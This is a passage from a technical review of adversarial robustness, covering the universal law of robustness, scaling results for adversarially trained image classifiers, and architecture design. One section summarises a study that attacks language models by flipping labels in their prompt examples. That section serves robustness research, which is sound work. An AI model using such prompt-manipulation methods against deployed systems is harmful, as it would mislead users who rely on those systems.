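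CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 3,072 values per image, so nd is about 154 million. One standard WideResNet has fewer parameters than that, and another has more. The last column repeats the calculation with 40 dimensions, for reasons explained below.

| Network | Parameters | √(nd/p) with d = 3,072 | √(nd/p) with d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36M | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 266M | 0.76 | 0.09 |

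The ratio between the rows is more informative than the values, because the unknown constants cancel. The larger network could be about 2.7 times as smooth as the smaller one. The values guarantee very little. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) derives a version of the law with explicit constants, which include a factor of 1/512. If c is 1, that version guarantees only that the smaller network's Lipschitz constant is at least about 0.002, although Peter did not try to optimise the constants.

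The law also assumes inputs with a typical length of about 1, while a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14 after subtracting the mean, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, or 0.125 once images are rescaled to a length of about 1. A function with a Lipschitz constant of 2.1 would then move by at most 0.26, too little to turn an output of +1 negative. So even at face value, the bound doesn't rule out that a network of 36 million parameters could resist the standard attack.

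The pixel count is probably also the wrong value for d. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so images occupy a curved surface in pixel space with far fewer dimensions. In the proof, d only describes how tightly smooth functions concentrate, which depends on the surface. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law holds with d set to the surface's dimension if the surface is suitably curved. They cite estimates of slightly more than 10 dimensions for MNIST (28×28 images of handwritten digits) and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 also had 40, nd would be 2 million, and both WideResNets would have far more parameters than that.

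The law's prediction for ImageNet depends on the choice of d. Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixels, and conclude that a good robust model needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion, so they suggest that the networks may have been too small, though they call this discussion highly speculative. With 40 dimensions, the same calculation gives 560 million parameters, which is within the range of those existing networks. However, a surface that is small in extent behaves as if it had more dimensions, so 40 may be too low. Bubeck and Sellke also count the 14 million images of the full collection, while the usual 1,000-class training set has about 1.3 million. For MNIST they estimate one to ten million parameters, but in the capacity experiment by Mądry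 and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The factor d comes entirely from isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops that assumption and, for inputs in a bounded region, proves a bound of order √(n/p). This bound doesn't rule out a robust network with about n parameters, which by rule of thumb is the number needed just to fit the points. The paper also proves a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds at any model size, but n^(1/d) is only 1.004 for CIFAR-10's pixel dimension. The case for very large networks therefore depends on whether images concentrate in the way isoperimetry requires.

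Some assumptions can be weakened with little effect on the bound. Peter shows that the original rate still holds when smooth functions concentrate less tightly (with exponential instead of Gaussian tails), provided that p isn't too large relative to n. It also holds when successive inputs depend on each other as in a Markov chain. For a model with K outputs, the bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant weakens by a factor of √K, or about 3.2 for ten classes. Peter removes this factor for noise that doesn't depend on the input.

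In general, the law needs some limit on parameter size. Without one, a single parameter can encode a choice among an enormous number of functions, so the parameter count no longer limits the network's flexibility. Bubeck and Sellke use this idea to build a three-layer network that violates the law. For two layers, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured in 2021 that a network with m hidden units has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/m), whatever the size of its weights. Shmalo (2026) proved this up to a logarithmic factor in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*. The proof covers piecewise-linear activations, including ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

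Shmalo's proof relies on the creases in such a function. Each hidden unit creases the function along a flat sheet, and creases on different sheets can't cancel. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, no crease can change its slope by more than 2L. This bounds the function's effective parameters even when the original weights are huge. Smooth activations have no creases, and the conjecture remains open for them at most widths.

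The bound applies only to models that fit the noise, so a small network can be smooth if training stops early enough. Bubeck and Sellke mention this and cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which early stopping helped. Distillation, which trains a small network to copy a large one, doesn't avoid the bound, because the small network still has too few parameters. The bound for it improves by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network.

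Another gap is that the law covers functions with continuous outputs, while a classifier outputs a label. Rescaling a classifier's scores changes their Lipschitz constant without changing the labels. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. If a classifier's training error is a fixed margin below the best true error rate in its class, this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)), under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions. When p is close to n, the average distance is at most about 1/√d, and keeping it constant as d grows again takes about nd parameters. The proof treats the class as finite and uses the logarithm of its size as p. The result supports the law's scaling for the average distance to a classifier's boundary, but doesn't cover robust accuracy.

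### A large network can still be sensitive

The law is a lower bound, so it can show that a network is too small but not that it is robust. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters can be enough for a smooth fit by placing a smooth bump of the right sign around every training point. The resulting function fits the data and has a bounded Lipschitz constant, but it returns zero on almost every new input because random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly always farther apart than the width of a bump. Fitting the training set smoothly therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will classify new images correctly under attack.

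Training may also fail to find a smooth solution even when one exists. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, compared two simplified models that ordinary gradient descent fits exactly to the training data. One is a random features model, a two-layer network in which only the output weights are trained and the first layer keeps its random initial values. The other uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which approximates a network by a linear function of its weights near their starting point. They measured sensitivity as the length of the gradient at a new input multiplied by the input's length.

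If n grows more slowly than d^1.5, the random features model's sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of n, the number of training examples, for a broad class of activations. Sixty-four times as much data doubles this lower limit, however many parameters the model has. The NTK model's sensitivity reaches the law's √(nd/p) if its activation is even (giving the same output for x and −x), so it becomes robust at about nd parameters. Whether a model of a given size is robust can therefore depend on which parameters are trained and which activation it uses.

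### When extra parameters make things worse

Adversarial training doesn't necessarily make the random features model robust. Hassani and Javanmard (2022) derived an exact formula for the adversarially trained model's error under attack in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*. The formula holds in the limit where the numbers of parameters, examples and dimensions grow in proportion. Their data follow a linear relation, with or without added noise, and the attacker's perturbations are bounded in ℓ2 norm.

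Without an attacker, the test error is lowest when the number of parameters is infinite. On noiseless data with three examples per dimension and an attack budget of up to 0.5, the error under attack is lowest at some finite size, and adding parameters beyond that size increases it. With a budget of 1 or more, the trained model does worse at every size than a model that always predicts zero. An attack of length 1 is very strong here, because it can change the true function's output by as much as that output typically varies, so the result at smaller budgets is stronger evidence against the view that larger models are safer.

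This doesn't contradict the law, which applies only to models that fit the data below the noise level. Hassani and Javanmard argue that a robust model may do better by trading some accuracy on the training points for accuracy in the regions around them. A small model can then be smooth because it doesn't fit all the training data. It's doubtful how far this carries over to image classifiers, since their model never trains its first layer and so can't learn its own features.

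The effects of width and depth also depend on how training starts. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied fully connected ReLU networks in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely move from their initial values. With He initialisation, which gives the weights in a layer of width m a variance of 2/m, their upper bound on sensitivity is proportional to

√(L³m/d) · exp(−m/L³) + √(o/d),

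where L is now the number of layers and o the number of outputs. As width increases, the first term rises until m = L³/2 and then falls towards zero. For a ten-layer network the peak is at a width of 500. Widening a narrow network therefore makes the bound worse before it makes it better, which may partly explain why earlier theoretical papers disagreed about width. Greater depth makes the bound worse.

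LeCun initialisation halves the variance to 1/m, which reverses the effect of depth. Each additional layer multiplies the bound by about 0.71, so ten more layers reduce it by a factor of 32. But the smaller weights shrink the initial output as well as its response to a perturbation, so a smaller bound doesn't necessarily mean the answer is harder to change. Zhu and colleagues also average over random perturbations instead of taking the worst one. And because these are upper bounds, a network with a higher bound may still be less sensitive.

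The law of robustness offers little guidance on how to arrange a network's weights. Shared weights count only once, so a convolution adds few to the total, and in a sparse network mainly the non-zero weights matter. For a network with D layers the bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), which seems to give deeper networks an advantage. But that advantage almost vanishes if the product of the layers' largest stretching factors stays moderate, as many training methods are designed to ensure.

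### Fitting robustly and generalising robustly

Adversarial training can bring robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set close to 100%, while robust accuracy on test images stays much lower. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) attributes this gap to a difference in the network size needed to robustly fit the training images and to robustly classify new ones. The paper assumes two well-separated classes, which guarantees that a smooth robust classifier exists, and calculates how large a ReLU network must be to represent one.

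About nd parameters are enough for robustness on the training set alone, where n is the number of training points and d is their dimension. Li and colleagues could prove only that at least about √(nd) are necessary. For CIFAR-10 these figures are 154 million and 12,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the true requirement is very uncertain. Memorising the same points without robustness can take as few as about √n parameters, or 224, because a specially constructed network can store many labels in the digits of one weight. No one would train such a network, so parameter counts in theory can be far from those in practice.

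The network size needed for robust accuracy on new data can grow exponentially with d, even when the budget is arbitrarily small and a plane separates the two classes, so that a very simple classifier is accurate. The three squares give some idea of why. A plane can separate points that lie just on either side of it, but a robust boundary has to bend around the region surrounding each point. In d dimensions, exponentially many such regions fit along the plane, and a network of moderate size can't make all those bends independently.

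If the data lie on a surface with k dimensions, the requirement is exponential in k instead. That is a great improvement, but 2^k is still about a trillion when k = 40. Li and colleagues conjecture that limited capacity, rather than a defect in training algorithms, explains poor robust accuracy on test images. But their theorem concerns the worst case among well-separated data, and natural images may have a far simpler boundary. If they don't, nd parameters would be far too few, and practical increases in size would bring only slow gains.

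### A capacity result for in-context learning

Similar theory now exists for language models. In-context learning means that a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, analyse a single layer of linear attention that learns linear regression in this way. Their attacker doesn't alter an individual input. Instead, the attacker shifts the distribution from which the tasks come, by a distance of at most ρ. The worst-case error is then at most

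normal error + C₁·ρ·√(d/m) + C₂·ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N,

where m is the dimension of an attention head, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and d is the dimension of the regression inputs. They conclude that the largest shift the model can safely withstand grows as √m. The ρ²/√N term doesn't depend on m, so for a fixed number of examples, the formula supports this growth only while the term with √(d/m) dominates.

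The case for capacity rests entirely on the factor √(d/m), which comes from a scaling assumption. The trained layer is equivalent to ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), and the sensitivity that Zhang, Zhang and Liu calculate for ridge regression doesn't contain m. The appendix adds the dependence on m "under the linear multi-head scaling assumptions". The theorem therefore assumes, without independent support, that larger heads make the model less sensitive.

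Their tests on 21 pretrained models, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, use a different attack, which flips the labels of some examples in the prompt. The safe level is the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stays above 70%. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose with model size up to 3 billion parameters. With four examples in the prompt, it was 0.60 for the 3-billion model and 0.57 for the 7-billion model. Both values are above 0.5, the largest share tested. A model that still answers correctly when most of the labels are wrong must also be relying on what it learned in training. Across all 21 models, the safe level had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on unaltered prompts, and models that couldn't do the task scored close to zero whatever their size. Zhang, Zhang and Liu present these tests as qualitative support and leave open whether the √m rule holds for the softmax attention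 that real language models use.

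## What added size buys under adversarial training

Theory leaves the required network size very uncertain, but experiments with adversarial training agree fairly well that larger networks are usually more robust when the architecture family and training procedure are held fixed. The gains are small. On CIFAR-10, doubling the parameter count of a WideResNet adds only about one percentage point of robust accuracy, and less beyond a few hundred million parameters. Changes to the training data and procedure have often added more.

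### Networks too small to learn

Mądry and colleagues trained convolutional networks of increasing size on MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on a pixel brightness scale from 0 to 1. The smallest had two filters in its first convolutional layer, four in its second and 64 units in a fully connected layer. Each later network doubled all three numbers.

Under PGD training, the smallest networks learned to give the same answer for every image, although they could learn to classify digits accurately when trained on clean images. A constant answer is right about a tenth of the time under any attack, and a network that can't separate the perturbed versions of different digits may do no better. Larger networks avoided this failure, and their training loss under attack kept falling as they grew. A network with convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units was 89.3%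 accurate under the strongest PGD attack in the study, which used 100 steps and 20 random restarts.

The collapse depends on the training objective as well as on size. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) used a modified form of adversarial training on MNIST. A network with layers of two filters, four filters and 64 units, the same as the smallest network in the earlier experiment, did not collapse. The only network that collapsed was half that size, and it did so at only one setting.

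Mądry and colleagues also reported that, among networks trained only on clean images, larger ones better resisted both the one-step attack and attacks transferred from another network. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) also found that widening a seven-layer network made transferred attacks less effective, but that it made the network more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack. The case for capacity therefore depends on results from adversarially trained networks tested with a strong attack.

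### Very deep networks on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested whether the benefit continues in networks that are already deep. They trained ResNets on ImageNet against a 30-step PGD attack and evaluated them against a 2,000-step one, both with a budget of 16/255. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, while the same change under standard training raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers, whereas the benefit of depth under standard training levelled off at around 200 layers.

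Depth also reduced the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. The adversarially trained ResNet-638 reached 68.7% clean accuracy, 6.1 points more than the adversarially trained ResNet-152. A ResNet-152 with standard training reached 78.9%, so the extra layers recovered more than a third of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

These robust accuracies aren't comparable with RobustBench scores because the attacks differ in two ways. The perturbation budget here is four times as large, but the attacker has to make the model predict a randomly chosen class, which is harder than causing any error.

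Training details mattered at least as much as depth. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using the mean and variance of the current batch of images, while the finished network uses stored averages instead. When Xie and Yuille switched to the stored averages for the last ten epochs of training, ResNet-152 gained 3.0 points, more than it gained from 186 extra layers. Removing clean images from the training batches raised robust accuracy much more, from 20.9% to 39.2%.

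### Width, depth and extra images on CIFAR-10

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) made the most systematic comparison of sizes from this period in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained WideResNets at four depths and three widths, first on CIFAR-10 alone and then with 500,000 extra images from a large web collection, labeled by a separate classifier. Four of the twelve networks illustrate the pattern. The parameter counts for the last three follow from the standard WideResNet design.

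| Network | Parameters | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36M | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| WideResNet-28-20 | 146M | 51.8% | 59.9% |
| WideResNet-46-15 | 147M | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| WideResNet-46-20 | 262M | 53.2% | 61.1% |

A sevenfold increase in size added 2.4 points without the extra images and 2.7 points with them, slightly less than one point per doubling. The extra images added 7.6 points for the smallest network, which made it more robust than the largest network without them.

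Larger networks don't always score higher. WideResNet-34-15 scored 51.1% on CIFAR-10 alone, while the smaller WideResNet-28-15 scored 51.8%. Ten runs of the baseline had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, so differences of a few tenths of a point between single networks mean little.

Gowal and colleagues then combined the changes that had worked best: the TRADES loss, a smoother activation function, a larger share of extra images in each batch, and a running average of the weights. With extra images, this recipe raised WideResNet-28-10's score from 58.4% to 62.8%, a gain of 4.4 points without enlarging the network. WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million parameters and is more than seven times as large, reached 65.9% with the same recipe, a further gain of 3.1 points.

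Large networks can also look robust because the attack is weak. Gowal and colleagues trained one WideResNet-70-16 with a different loss, MART, which gives more weight to misclassified examples. It scored 71.1% under 20 steps of PGD and 60.6% under their stronger set of attacks. That gap is more than three times the gain from the sevenfold increase in size.

### More compute on a fixed set of images

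Debenedetti and colleagues asked how far extra computing power could take adversarial training. They trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, using four WideResNets with 36 to 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the training data included one million synthetic images. They divided the range of training compute into 19 bins, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each bin and fitted

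accuracy (%) = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01,

where FLOPs is the total for the whole training run. An exponent of 0.01 is tiny. A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies accuracy by 1000^0.01, or about 1.07, which would take a model from 60% to 64%. The paper rounds the exponent to two decimals, so the true multiplier could be anywhere from about 1.04 to 1.11. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95, so the same thousandfold increase would use about 700 times as much electricity.

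The formula is useful only for such ratios, because the paper doesn't specify its unit for counting operations. With raw counts, the formula would give about 80% for the largest runs, but the best model reached only 60.1%.

Model size mattered more when the training data included synthetic images. Adding these images shrank the large differences in accuracy produced by the choice of loss and the use of weight averaging, and model size explained more of the remaining differences. This makes sense if a network trained on 50,000 images soon runs out of new information, whatever its capacity. The experiments by Gowal and colleagues provide only weak support for this pattern, since extra images raised the benefit of a sevenfold increase in size by just 0.3 points.

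The absolute scores in this study are probably too low. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier WideResNet-70-16 using the same settings and got 59.9% accuracy, compared with the published 63.6%. They checked their code and settings but didn't find the cause. The 3.7-point difference is larger than most gains from size in this literature.

### Growing the network and the data together

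Bartoldson and colleagues increased the number of training images along with the size of the network. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and in nearly all runs the network saw each image only once. They also varied image quality by using different generators and numbers of generation steps. They measured quality by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. An FID of zero means the statistics match, and the seven sets of images ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

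Their main formula predicts the TRADES loss on attacked test images from the number of parameters N, the number of training images D and the FID, written here as q. With the fitted constants it is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + q)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + q)^0.16.

The first term is the loss due to limited network size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. The third is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images of the given quality. Worse images increase this remaining loss and reduce the part that more images can remove. A separate linear fit converts loss to accuracy, with each 0.1 decrease in loss corresponding to a gain of about 7.5 points.

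The size term shrinks slowly as networks grow. Going from 36 to 360 million parameters with the same data reduces it from 0.103 to 0.059, which raises robust accuracy by about 3.3 points. For an increase from 36 to 267 million, the formula gives 2.9 points, close to the 3.1 that Gowal and colleagues measured with different data. Even an infinitely large network would gain only about 4.4 points over one with 366 million parameters if the training images stayed the same.

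#### Dividing a compute budget

Bartoldson and colleagues found that training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for language models. Much of the difference comes from convolutions, which reuse each weight at many positions, so one pass through these WideResNets takes about 290 operations per parameter. Finding the attack and updating the weights takes as many operations as 27 such passes.

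The best split of a fixed compute budget between network size (N) and number of training images (D) is the one that minimises the loss. With good images, the best N grows as compute^0.48 and the best D as compute^0.52, so a hundredfold increase in compute should go into a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many images. With the worst images, an alternative fit gives exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so most of the budget should go into size, because extra images of that quality add little.

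This analysis implied that a WideResNet-70-16, one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks at the time, was too large for its training budget. It had 267 million parameters and an AutoAttack accuracy of 70.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters, which reached 71.6%. The smaller network needs less computation per image, so it could train on more than three times as many images. The two runs differ in how they divided their compute between network size and training images, so the comparison doesn't show that size itself reduces robustness.

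The result also allows a smaller network, since halving the optimal size and training on more data to compensate raises total compute by only about 10%.

A WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million samples (some of them repeated), reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images. It was 4.6 times as large as the WideResNet-82-8 and used far more compute, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.1 points higher.

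### How far the two fits extend

The two studies seem to disagree about how much compute improves accuracy. According to the formula of Debenedetti and colleagues, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.07. The constants from Bartoldson and colleagues, with their best images and the best division of the compute budget, give an accuracy of about 60% at 10^18 operations and 73% at 10^21, a multiplier of 1.22.

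The main reason is probably limited data. Debenedetti and colleagues had at most about a million distinct images, so extra compute went into larger networks, stronger attacks and repeated passes over the same images. Gowal and colleagues found that repetition can even do harm, as doubling training from 200 to 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 points. The exponent of 0.01 applies only when compute grows and the supply of images doesn't.

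The extrapolation fails quickly, according to a rough check. If an epoch is 50,000 images, the 366-million-parameter WideResNet used about 34 times as much compute as the largest of the 320 runs. With that increase, the power law would raise the study's best score from 60.1% to 62.3%, but the WideResNet reached 73.7%. The failed reproduction could account for only a few points of the difference. The power law also has no ceiling, but it would exceed 100% only with about 10^22 times as much compute as the best model used. For any realistic amount of compute, the assumption that the data stay fixed is a much bigger problem than the missing ceiling.

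Bartoldson and colleagues' formula puts the ceiling on robust accuracy at about 90% if the generated training images are ideal, with an FID of zero. With the best images available in the study, which had an FID of 1.65, the ceiling is about 84%. They estimate that reaching 90%, their figure for human performance, would take roughly 10^30 operations even with unlimited ideal images, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors at the time. The formula's constants imply that the network would have about 3 trillion parameters.

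This estimate relies much more on the formula than the budget advice does. The largest run in the fit used about 2.5 × 10^20 operations, and 10^30 is about four billion times as many. The ceiling also depends on the assumed form of the curve. A second formula that fits the same kind of runs has a loss floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. A third has no floor, and at 10^25 operations it gives a loss of 0.50 (about 88% accuracy), while the other two give 0.61 and 0.63 (about 80% and 79%).

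Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to choose network sizes for new runs slightly outside the range it was fitted to, and the best of those runs beat the previous record. It is therefore reasonable to use the formula for budgets perhaps ten times larger than those in the fit, with WideResNets, CIFAR-10 and this kind of adversarial training. The figure of 10^30 is better treated as a rough indication that scaling the current method would take an impractical amount of compute. A better generator, architecture or training algorithm would change the formula's constants, and Bartoldson and colleagues recommend working on those improvements instead.

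### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling below 100% could be an artefact of the curve fitting, or the task could be impossible for some images. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the clean versions.

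The attack lowered people's average accuracy on the images by 25%. If people classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5%, and GPT-4's would be 85.3%.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of these, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class. In one example, AutoAttack had altered an image of a horse so that people no longer saw a horse. The remaining invalid images had become ambiguous and showed no clear object.

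A change of 8/255 can have this effect because CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and the attack targeted a robust model. An undefended network reacts to faint patterns that people ignore, so an attacker can fool it without changing what people see. Adversarial training removes much of that sensitivity, so the attack has to alter shapes and shading that matter to people too. This fits an earlier finding by Gaziv and colleagues that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

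Leaving out the invalid images raises the best model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate from 90.5% to 96.5%, so the gap between them stays at about 17 points.

The human estimate is less reliable than its agreement with the 90% ceiling suggests. All three participants belonged to the research team, and they weren't tested on the 7,371 images that the model classified correctly. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions, so some of their errors on attacked images aren't due to the attack. The attacks targeted the model, so the study doesn't measure how people would do against perturbations designed to fool people. The evidence that some attacked images no longer match their original labels is convincing, but the close match between the two 90% figures may be partly coincidence, especially since the alternative formula puts the ceiling at 87%.

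### The current records

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) still ranked the 366-million-parameter WideResNet-94-16 first on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks in February 2026. A variant of the same network, with the MeanSparse method applied after training, was second at 73.1% robust accuracy, and the 79-million-parameter WideResNet-82-8 was third. The second-place model is probably the one listed at 75.3% in Bunzel's data, since the clean accuracies match. The 73.1% figure is safer because RobustBench ranks models by their lowest reliable score, which can come from an attack designed for a particular defence.

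The RobustBench entries also let us compare networks of different sizes from a single 2021 project by Rebuffi and colleagues. They trained all four networks with one million synthetic images, according to the leaderboard notes copied in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website.

| Network | Approximate parameters | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11M | 56.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36M | 60.7% |
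| WideResNet-70-16 | 267M | 64.2% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 415M | 64.6% |

The gain per doubling falls from more than two points at the top of the table to about 0.6 at the bottom. The last step adds nearly 150 million parameters and gains 0.4 points.

Changes in training have raised robust accuracy more than increases in size have. Among the WideResNet-28-10 networks on RobustBench that were trained with extra or synthetic images, robust accuracy ranges from 54.9% for a 2019 entry to 67.7% for a 2023 one, although all have about 36 million parameters. The 2023 network beats every entry in the table, including one more than ten times its size.

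On ImageNet, changes in training have made a similar difference between networks of the same size. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) cites AutoAttack accuracies of 46.8% for Swin-S, with about 50 million parameters, and 47.4% for Swin-B, with 88 million. One of the newer Swin-B models described earlier reaches 53.1%. Later training therefore added 5.7 points at the same size, compared with the 0.6 points gained by moving from Swin-S to Swin-B.

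The largest well-known attempt to scale up adversarial training is AdvXL, from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They adversarially trained ViT-g, a vision transformer with about a billion parameters, on DataComp-1B, a dataset of roughly a billion captioned web images. To limit the compute needed, they did most of the training with a weak attack and reduced images, then finished with a short stage using a stronger attack and full-size images. The resulting model beat the previous ImageNet record for robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by 11.4 points.

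That gain is far larger than any that increased size has produced on CIFAR-10, and it shows that adversarial training still works with a billion parameters. The amount of data and the training method also changed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that much of the gain came from the extra data, and that a billion-parameter network trained on ImageNet's usual 1.3 million images would have gained far less.

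## How the parameters are arranged: residual, mobile and transformer designs under adversarial training

A WideResNet gains about one point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 each time its size doubles. Rearranging the same number of parameters can add several points, and networks of similar size differ even more on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared adversarially trained networks with 22 to 29 million parameters and found robust accuracies from 33% to 50% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Both design and training contribute to that range, but their effects are hard to separate because a design that does well under one training recipe may do badly under another.

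### Wider networks need more weight on stability

Robust accuracy depends on both clean accuracy and stability under attack. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the two separately. They define perturbation stability as the share of all test images whose predicted label stays the same under attack, whether or not that label is correct. A network that gives every image the same label therefore has perfect stability, even though it is useless as a classifier.

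Researchers trained 34-layer WideResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and attacked them with 20-step PGD. In TRADES, β sets the weight on keeping predictions stable when the input is perturbed.

| Width factor | Clean accuracy, β = 6 | Stability, β = 6 | Robust accuracy, β = 6 | Best β | Robust accuracy, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 9 | 48.0% |
| 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 12 | 55.6% |
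| 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 18 | 56.4% |

At β = 6, the value from the original TRADES work, wider networks were more accurate on clean images but less stable. Doubling the width from 5 to 10 slightly lowered robust accuracy. Tripling β raised the widest network's stability to 72.0% and its robust accuracy by more than two points, but lowered its clean accuracy to 82.2%. Earlier researchers had often tuned β on a small network and reused it on a large one, which would hide some of the benefit of width.

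The evidence that extra width can harm robustness is much weaker than the evidence for retuning β. The drop from 54.5% to 54.2% is about the size of the variation between repeated runs, and it appears only under PGD. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, FAB and Square Attack, the network of width 10 was already ahead by 0.5 to 1 point at β = 6. Raising β to 18 also helped less under these attacks, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Wu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on a network's sensitivity that grows with the square root of its width, and their gradient measurements during training suggest that wider networks really are more sensitive.

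Searching for the best β on a wide network takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues tune β on a narrow network and record the ratio between its clean loss and its stability loss. They then adjust β during the wide network's training so that the ratio stays the same. For the width-10 network, this took 50 GPU hours instead of 192 and gave the same robust accuracy as the full search. With this adjustment and extra unlabeled images, WideResNet-28-20 scored 61.8% under AutoAttack and WideResNet-28-10 scored 60.0%. The gain is slightly less than one point per doubling of the parameter count, in line with the other CIFAR-10 results.

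### Which layers hold the parameters

A WideResNet has three stages. From one stage to the next, the height and width of the feature maps halve and the number of channels doubles. A block in the last stage therefore has 16 times as many weights as a block in the first, but applies them at a sixteenth as many positions, so both need about the same computation. In WideResNet-34-10, roughly three quarters of the 46 million parameters are in the last stage.

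The parameters in the last stage are the least useful for robustness. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, trained 125 versions of WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, with one, three, five, seven or nine blocks in each of the three stages. The standard design, with five blocks per stage, ranked 45th for robustness. The best design had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last. It scored 54.0% under PGD, compared with 51.4% for the standard design, and had half as many parameters. The five most robust networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. Networks of about 20 million parameters differed by up to six points, and some of them beat networks with more than 80 million.

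Narrowing the last stage worked as well as shortening it. Cutting its width factor from 10 to 4 raised robust accuracy from 52.0% to 54.3% and left the network with 17 million parameters. When Huang, Wang and colleagues halved the width of this narrowed network throughout, it still scored 54.1% with 4.3 million parameters, less than a tenth of the original number. Removing the last stage entirely, however, lowered robust accuracy by two points. Shortening and narrowing the stage together gave no gain over the standard design, and no combination of the best depths and widths beat narrowing alone.

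Huang, Wang and colleagues found that trimming the last stage made the network's output less sensitive to perturbations and its predicted labels more stable. They suggest that the last stage matters most for sensitivity because it is closest to the output. Trimming it may therefore have some of the same effect as increasing β.

The search probably exaggerates the benefit, because it picks the best of 125 networks using the same test images that it scores them on. Results for the same design also vary by 0.6 or 0.7 points between Huang, Wang and colleagues' experiments. They used AutoAttack to compare an ordinary WideResNet of 66 million parameters with a reshaped one of 68 million, which had wide early stages and a narrow last stage. The reshaped network was 0.9 to 1.6 points better under three training losses, and 0.6 points better with 500,000 extra images. A similar change to DenseNet-121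 gained only 0.2 points.

Although the two networks have equal parameter counts, the reshaped one needs 19.1 billion operations per image and the ordinary one 9.6 billion, according to Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. Moving weights to an earlier stage raises the operation count because they are applied at more positions, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

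### Residual networks redesigned for robustness

Huang, Lu and colleagues changed both the blocks and their arrangement. They trained more than 1,200 networks to decide on a family of four, RobustResNet-A1 to A4. They kept the residual connections, which Cazenavette and colleagues had found to help robustness.

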